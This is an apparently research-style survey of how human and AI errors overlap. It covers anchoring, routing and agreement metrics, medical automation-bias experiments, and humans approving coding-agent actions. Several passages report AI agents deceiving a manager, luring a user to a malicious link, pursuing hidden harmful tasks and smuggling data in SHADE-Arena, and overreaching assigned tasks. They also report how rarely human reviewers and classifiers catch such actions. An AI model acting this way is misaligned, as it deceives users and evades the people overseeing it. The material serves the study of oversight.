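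This comparison roughly separates shared blind spots from anchoring. Unaided committees failed on 63% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, and Sonnet's proposals cannot have caused those failures. Committees given candidate answers failed on 79%. Anchoring would explain the 16-point increase if the two groups of raters were otherwise comparable.

The comparison is observational, so the two groups of raters may have differed in ability. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies on Prolific, a website for recruiting participants, and have no record of assigning people at random. For the robot orders, 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements and 43 supplied the judgements made with subtasks. Still, a less able group should do worse on all kinds of items. The raters who saw subtasks did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if they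 were following it.

The table also compares people with the answers the models gave on their own, which could differ from the suggestions a rater saw. For two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. Accuracy on the fact searches fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers, and poorer suggestions may explain some of the drop.

One item concerns a trading agent that bought shares after repeated insider tips. The agent told its manager about the tips and said it had considered them but not acted on them directly. Its report is labeled not deceptive in the answer key because it discloses the tips, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's preferred candidate answer was that the report obscured the real reason for the trade. All three raters who saw the candidate answers called the report deceptive, though with less confidence than the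 unaided raters had in their answers.

Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's favoured candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% of the time on preferred replies. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet favoured, so they must have been persuaded by its arguments or found the same answer attractive themselves. The subtasks often left raters little to do, and on the cultural questions Gemini filled in 96% of them in advance.

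Xu and colleagues found a milder effect when they showed people the model's two most likely answers, which they did only for items where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Showing suggestions therefore doesn't always reduce the number of corrections, but it didn't clearly increase them in either study.

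Their method of dividing items into subtasks failed completely on deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the item into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and cats, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Corrections that routing fails to find

The possible gain of twelve or thirteen points can be achieved only if a router can tell when the person is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and person-model pairing. For each one, they used the routing rule that scored best on the test items, which biases the result upward. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than relying on either the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

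Some rules did slightly better when applied to all 3,163 test items together. The best combined unaided committees with Sonnet and raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 68.0%. An oracle router would have reached 79.1%, so the rule gained about one of the 12 percentage points available.

The rules mostly failed by not using the human answer. With Gemini, one rule chose the model every time and missed all 418 corrections the committees could have supplied. Another chose the committee on only 54 items and obtained 15 corrections. A third, which compared how consistent each side's answers were, obtained 86 corrections.

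A model's consistency is a poor guide to its accuracy when it repeats the same mistake. In 39 cases involving unsafe robot orders, the committee was right but all five of Sonnet's answers were wrong in the same way. Because Sonnet was unanimous, the rule treated it as at least as reliable as the committee and kept its answer. Across the three datasets on safety and deception, this rule and two routers that read the question all missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available. On the other datasets, all three missed only 3% or 4% in common.

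The routers that read the question followed written instructions based on the patterns Xu and colleagues had found, such as sending cases of social manipulation to people and cases of technical sabotage to the model. These routers did no better than the model alone on the new datasets. Patterns that explain disagreements in one dataset may not identify them in another.

### Measures that can hide an overlap

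A reader who compares such studies has to check what each one calls agreement. Raw agreement is the share of items on which both parties are right or both are wrong. In vision research, many studies instead use Cohen's kappa (κ), which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied to errors under the name "error consistency" in *Beyond accuracy* (2020):

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

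When two parties are equally accurate, kappa and phi are equal. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this shared value is the share of responses one party would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap.

When accuracies differ, neither kappa nor phi can reach 1, and kappa's maximum is lower than phi's. The table shows the worst case, in which the engineer who is right on 80% of migrations shares all of the agent's mistakes.

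| Agent's accuracy | Raw agreement if errors are independent | Raw agreement at total overlap | κ at total overlap | φ at total overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 81% | 0.08 | 0.20 |

For the 99% accurate agent, a kappa of 0.08 suggests that the errors are independent, even though the engineer can't correct any of the agent's errors. Raw agreement is just as uninformative, because it is nearly the same whether there is no excess overlap or total overlap. Reporting the opportunity together with both accuracies avoids this problem.

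The 0.4 that Steyvers and colleagues found between people and networks also isn't equivalent to Shi and colleagues' 0.41, because a correlation between underlying signals is larger than the phi it produces. If two parties are each right on 80% of yes/no items and their signals correlate at 0.4, phi is about 0.23.

Estimates of kappa from small samples are noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed well-known comparisons between people and vision models, the general gap between human and machine behaviour remained, but many reported differences between individual models did not. The differences between tasks in Shi and colleagues' data need similar caution because several of the datasets have fewer than 400 test items.

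### Labels, items and raters

When the answer key is wrong on a yes/no item, two correct answers count as a joint error. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of such items and the engineer on 80%, with independent errors, but the key is wrong on a random 10%. The measured phi is then 0.26 instead of zero. The same rate of key errors would add only about 0.06 for parties as inaccurate as those in Shi and colleagues' study, because they are less often both right. Shi and colleagues required keys that were at least 90% accurate, so random key errors can't explain most of their 0.41. The distortion will grow as models become more accurate.

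Errors in an answer key aren't always random. Both 2026 studies use transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent pursues a hidden harmful task alongside its official one. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive only if the hidden task succeeded. If an agent tries to leak data and fails, a person and a model who both notice the attempt are both marked wrong. Shi and colleagues read a transcript in which raters seemed to have relied too much on a model's suspicion, and found that the agent had in fact smuggled data out.

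For the preferred replies, the answer key records which of two replies the original user liked better, but raters didn't see the earlier conversation. In one case, both models and all the assisted raters rejected a reply because it mentioned a film for no apparent reason, but the user may well have been talking about that film earlier.

The choice of items affects the opportunity even more directly. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model was less than 70% accurate, and rejected several realistic ones because models already scored about 95% on them. This suits a study of how to combine judgements, but the resulting 12.7% doesn't predict what a deployed agent would gain by asking. An agent that is right on 99% of its cases has an opportunity of at most 1%, whoever it asks.

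Mixing easy and hard items can also raise phi, as Eckhardt and Lee's model shows. The average phi within the datasets is about 0.38, close to the overall 0.41, so differences between the datasets aren't the main cause here. Differences in difficulty within each dataset may still contribute a good deal.

Most of these raters were crowd workers, who knew nothing about the items beyond what they could read or look up. The engineer who remembers the warehouse's label program has a kind of evidence that these tests leave out. Experts may therefore share fewer mistakes with a model, but there is little evidence for this. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares the majority vote of 48 experts with a pair of specially trained models on 89 research pitches in management. The experts alone were right on 13 pitches, the models alone on 32, both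 on 24 and neither on 20. Phi is about 0.03, so the errors were nearly independent, but the margin of error is wide with only 89 items, and the experts were right only 42% of the time. The physicians in Zöller and colleagues' data were also experts, and their errors clearly overlapped with the models'.

Raters counted as unaided may also have had some AI help. Xu and colleagues allowed participants to use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely only on AI. Shi and colleagues prohibited outside help for the robot orders, but don't know what raters used on the other tasks. If some human answers came from a chatbot, the measured overlap is partly between two models.

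An agent usually asks one person, but most of these figures are for a vote. On the cultural questions, a single rater was right 60.2% of the time and a committee of three 71.0%. The opportunity against Sonnet was 9.3% for a single rater and 10.9% for the committee. Phi was also lower for the single rater, at about 0.33 compared with 0.42, but this is no advantage, because it comes from individuals making more random, careless mistakes that a model doesn't share.

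The number of voters can reverse a result. In an early version of Shi and colleagues' data, each fact-search question had about seven unaided answers but only three AI-assisted ones. The larger panels voted more accurately, so AI assistance looked harmful until the researchers removed the extra answers.

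## Experiments in which people see wrong AI advice

Shi and colleagues' raters who had AI help shared more of the models' mistakes than those who didn't, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Experimenters can reduce this doubt by controlling who sees which advice. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where a computer's suggestion corresponds to the agent's proposal and a clinician makes the final decision.

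### Cancers that the software didn't mark

Some of the earliest evidence came from the research on redundant software. Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the review of design diversity with Littlewood, belonged to a group that treated a person and a computer aid as two components that might fail together. The aid was computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) so that the person reading it doesn't overlook them.

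Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 trained readers 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them, marking either the wrong places or nothing. The readers asked for further tests on 52% of the cancers, compared with about 80% in ordinary practice. Because the cancers might have been hard to see, 19 other readers then judged the same cases without the marks.

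| What the software did | Cancers | Caught by readers without the marks | Caught by readers with the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 46% | 21% |

Readers who never saw the software's output missed 54% of the cancers it left unmarked but only 10% of those it marked correctly, so the readers and the software tended to miss the same cancers. Readers who saw the output missed 79% of the unmarked cancers, so roughly two thirds of their misses would probably have happened without it. Six of the 30 cancers may have been invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers caught 54% of the unmarked cancers when they worked alone and 33% with the software.

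The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with the software also caught fewer of the correctly marked cancers, although this nine-point difference could be due to chance. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, the software's failure to mark cancers explains about 16 points of the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers.

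The software had marked nothing on these mammograms, and readers seem to have taken that as reassurance. This was fairly reasonable, since the software placed about two marks on an average case and readers knew from an earlier trial that it missed few cancers. They were slow to notice that it had become less reliable. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

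Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or may have noticed something and then dismissed it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of eye movements that supports the first explanation. When an AI failed to flag cancers, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

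In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the marks, in random order, and their average performance hardly changed. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data and found effects in opposite directions. With the marks, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

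The software had marked most of the easier cancers but only about a quarter of the harder ones, so the best readers lost accuracy on the cancers it most often missed. But Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results. Readers selected for high scores without the marks would also tend to score lower with them by chance, although the researchers argue that this had little influence. With only six readers in the group, the size of the loss is very uncertain.

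### Errors planted on purpose

The CAD software made real errors, mostly on cancers that people also find hard. Experimenters who invent the advice can instead put errors in cases that people would normally get right. This measures anchoring more clearly, but it doesn't show how often a real system's errors would coincide with a person's.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

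| Radiologists | Number | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the beginners. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

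The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Some may have rejected a wrong category and then picked another wrong one, which would make the catch rate higher than the last column shows. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated.

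A smaller experiment includes the missing comparison with people working alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's findings and once without. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time working alone, but only 23% of the time when they saw the AI's finding. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the experiment can't show that experience protects people completely.

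Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, and physicians can be trained to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included evaluating their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

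Physicians who saw AI recommendations with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who saw unaltered recommendations. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 points. The physicians shown errors also put the correct diagnosis first less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. These results average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points and diagnostic accuracy by about 37 points on the affected cases.

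NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. Like the mammography experiment, the trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without advice. But its results suggest that a course on the limits of language models isn't enough to prevent anchoring.

In everyday clinical work, people may copy less than such experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. These results are evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence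 about wrong advice, because physicians could occasionally adopt a mistaken suggestion without much effect on the overall comparison.

### Giving the AI too little weight

People often gain little from an AI that is better than they are, which suggests that they don't simply adopt whatever it proposes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

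*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first released in 2023, examines why people make poor use of good advice. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five specialists.

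The AI had only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The estimates became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, made the radiologists' estimates 4% more accurate.

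To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

final log-odds = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × radiologist's own log-odds

Someone who combined the AI's evidence with their own reading correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the new part of the AI's evidence. The best-fitting model gives *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. This conflicts with a simple anchoring account, in which the AI's proposal overwhelms the person's judgement.

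Underweighting can't explain why the AI sometimes made estimates worse, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. The best-fitting model adds a second mistake, a form of correlation neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates 40%, and the AI then reports 30%. The AI has examined the same image and given a lower probability, so the right response may well be to go below 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as separate evidence will go up instead, because 30% is three times the usual rate. Giving that figure full weight would raise the estimate to 72%, and the estimated weights raise it to about 50%. In the data, too, radiologists' estimates rose on average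 when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

In this example, giving the AI little weight limits the damage from counting the X-ray twice, much as low trust did in Kong and colleagues' model. But it also wastes the AI's advice when it is right. Underweighting is consistent with the experiments with planted errors, because advice can pull people away from the answer they would have given alone (anchoring) and still move them less than it should (underweighting). When the advice is wrong, even a weak pull can turn a correct answer into a shared error.

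Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist who sees it, though the number would be much larger if radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment. The AI's effect also varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with it.

People's reliance on an AI can change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Rates of agreement can't show whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or were letting more of its errors through.

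### Telling people that the model was unsure

In most of these experiments, people see advice on every case, whereas an agent with a query policy asks only about some, usually the ones that are hard for it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested an arrangement much closer to a query policy. The model in the study sorted photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal, and deferred about 1% of them to a person.

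Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 photographs each, all of which a model had deferred to a human. For each photograph, people were told that the model had deferred, shown its prediction, given both pieces of information, or given neither. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's prediction was right on exactly half. The table gives people's accuracy, and its last two figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.

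| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the photograph | 58.4% |
| A message that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.4% |
| Both | about 58.9% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it would have answered. The researchers suspect that this message made people look harder, but they did not measure how long people took. The two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the message.

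Seeing the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how many answers the prediction could change. Without seeing a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, so only about a third of their answers could improve. On photographs that the model got wrong, 50.5% of their answers were right, so about half could get worse. In both cases, roughly one in six of the answers that would otherwise have differed from the prediction changed to match it.

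If a prediction persuades the same share of people whether it is right or wrong, it moves their average accuracy towards the model's. The correlation between the model's errors and theirs does not affect the result, just as it has no effect when an agent always obeys. Showing the prediction lowered people's accuracy here because the model was less accurate than they were on these photographs. An agent that asks about its hardest cases generally faces this problem, because its own answers are least reliable on those cases.

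Hiding the model's prediction didn't remove the shared errors. Even people who hadn't seen the model's answer were right half the time on its mistakes, which is no better than guessing on a yes/no question. Using the answers of people who saw only the deferral message would still have raised accuracy on the experiment's photographs from 50% to 61.9%. The gain in actual use would probably be smaller, since the model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the results would hold for other datasets, so a designer would need to test the messages on the people the agent will ask.

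### Answering before seeing the advice

A designer can keep an AI's proposal from influencing a person's answer by asking for the answer before showing the proposal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. The order matters less when the advice is mostly good, and asking first has drawbacks.

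*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start of each case. The other group wrote down their own answers first and then sent them to the AI, which gave its own assessment and pointed out where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

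Physicians who used the AI first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case. This difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

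The AI's second opinion still helped the physicians who answered first. Their initial answers scored only 75%, and the AI improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases while making them worse in 12. But the AI alone scored at least 87%, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. The physicians therefore had few AI mistakes to catch, so the trial doesn't show whether answering first would help them catch wrong advice more often.

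People who have committed to an answer also tend to keep it when correct advice contradicts it, as the datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues showed. This is harmful if the person makes the final decision. It matters less if the agent does, because the agent still has its own answer and needs only an independent one from the person to compare it with.

The agent also has to form its own view independently. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but judging by the transcripts, it didn't always do so. If an agent reads the engineer's reply about old_addresses before forming its own view, it may agree only because of what the engineer said. Recording the agent's estimate before it sends the question would avoid this.

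Giving their own answer first doesn't teach people how much evidence they share with an AI. In one version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists assessed all 50 patients without the AI before seeing its predictions, and data from this version contributed to the estimates that showed double counting. A radiologist can remember saying 40% and still treat the AI's 30% as new evidence.

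Warning people takes less effort than getting a separate first answer from them, but the warning has to be strong. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes three experiments in which people searched for cancers with a computer's help. Telling them beforehand about the drawbacks of such aids had no effect in the first experiment. A stronger warning with more explicit instructions reduced over-reliance in the other two.

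### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

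*AutoAnalysis* (2026) continues this work with AI agents that find new studies, extract their results and update the average. It estimates the loss at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps considerably with the earlier one, so the new estimate doesn't show that human-AI teams have got worse.

Neither average shows how much of the loss comes from correlated errors. The agent that is right on 90% of migrations and the engineer who is right on 80% could reach 87.4% together whether or not their errors are correlated. With independent errors, they would reach it if the final decision followed the engineer on 80% of the opportunity cases and 50% of the risk cases. With a phi of 0.4, they would reach it if the decision followed the engineer on 80% of the opportunity cases and 39% of the risk cases. Choosing better between their answers could gain up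 to 8 points over the agent alone in the first team but only 3.2 in the second, where the designer would do better to look for someone with different evidence. To tell the two teams apart, an experiment has to record what each party would have answered alone on every item, as well as what they decided together.

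## People approving the actions of AI agents

In most experiments with wrong advice, the participant's only task is to judge the case. People who supervise an agent usually have other work to do, and its requests for approval interrupt them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which the coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A developer can face dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day.

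### What an approval rate leaves open

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic sees such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Even careful people approve nearly everything if nearly everything is harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a developer approves 970. The 30 rejections could include anywhere from none to all 10 of the dangerous requests, so the approval rate doesn't show how well the developer catches them.

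Users reject an agent's proposals when the question interests them. They turned down 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. That figure doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because a user may reject a sound plan just to get a different one.

A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

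Yu and colleagues think that the reviewers had started to inspect agents' code less closely. They acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality and that the agents may have improved. The drop in comments fits both explanations, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. To decide between them, someone would have to count the defects that the reviewers let through.

Approving individual actions is only one way to supervise an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have moved their attention from single commands to the overall direction of the work.

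### One dangerous command in a coding session

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

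The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers rejected. That leaves 137 commands that both rejected and about 110 that both allowed.

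| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught six, about three fifths fewer. Phi is only 0.09, but it can't exceed 0.14 when the catch rates are this unequal. Having these testers review what the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

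A low catch rate also means that people must answer many requests for each dangerous command they stop. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, people who caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones would answer about 7,400 requests for each one they stopped. That number would be higher late in a session, because testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on but only about 5% of those that followed 50 or more other requests.

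Anthropic had a product decision to justify, since the August post announced that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team subscribers a week later. Willison, a software blogger, reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu had already said at a conference that the main risks were far lower than with the average human reviewer. The figures are still informative, but the test favored the classifier in some ways. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and the commands were obviously dangerous ones planted for the test, which an agent's real mistakes may not resemble.

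Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in this test, so the comparison covers only one of the two rates needed to evaluate a veto. The March post reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work.

That earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic collected these from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The collection therefore leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which matter most for shared errors.

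Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in what they worked on and how carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

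People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting files. Seven of these actions went beyond the agent's assigned tasks. The published figures imply that people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven, and that automated review by a model blocked about 54%. The study was too small to show which was better.

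Much of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6% probably comes from how often the actions were bad. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had also just practised judging examples of each kind of action. Neither figure is a general catch rate for people who supervise agents.

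A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for whether the agent could take each kind of action freely, had to ask first, or could never take it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their agent asked about 11 actions on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, and they had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Asking fewer questions therefore didn't make people more careful with the remaining ones, although the groups also differed in other ways.

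### Inattention, anchoring or a blind spot

An engineer who approves the deletion of old_addresses while a program still uses it is probably inattentive, anchored on the agent's proposal, or subject to the same blind spot as the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) likewise treats complacency and anchoring as separate obstacles to supervision. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, but inattention, anchoring or a shared blind spot can each lead a person to do that.

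An experiment could separate the causes by showing the same case to different engineers in three ways.

| What the engineer sees | If the cause is inattention | If it is anchoring | If it is a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open question and no proposal | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A single proposal, with time to examine it | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The same proposal among 50 routine ones | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

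Suppose engineers are randomly assigned to the three versions, and 20%, 35% and 60% of them, respectively, get the case wrong. Shared blind spots would then account for about 20 points of the 60% error rate, anchoring for 15 and inattention for 25. The open question has to be something like "Which programs read old_addresses?" because engineers can't judge a command they haven't seen.

Anthropic's test covers only the situation in the last row. The fall from 17% to 5% over a session suggests inattention, since a dangerous command doesn't become harder to recognise after 50 harmless ones. But testers who clicked through requests quickly would have reached the fiftieth more often, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

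Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. A shared blind spot is also unlikely if the commands were as obviously dangerous as Anthropic describes. Asking the testers afterwards to judge the same commands outside a coding task would have settled whether they had that blind spot. They may also have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, as well as on time and fatigue.

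### Checking without finding the defect

People can also miss errors while actively looking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure, which made the supplied checks fail and which a comment explained. In the last two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

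Participants readily recognised the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The share ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant's checking went. The table shows where it stopped in the 43 unsuccessful cases.

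| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, participants did more than the task required, so inattention explains few of the failures. Most of the extra checks couldn't have revealed the defect. One task was to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong. To find the error, a participant had to think of testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

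The study can't separate anchoring from shared blind spots, because nobody wrote the same functions without the agent. In the hardest task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged classes where one ended exactly as the next began. Only one of 12 participants fixed this. Programmers working alone might have made the same mistake, or they might have noticed the problem when deciding how to compare the two times. The defects were also planted, so the 39% doesn't show how often people would catch an agent's own errors.

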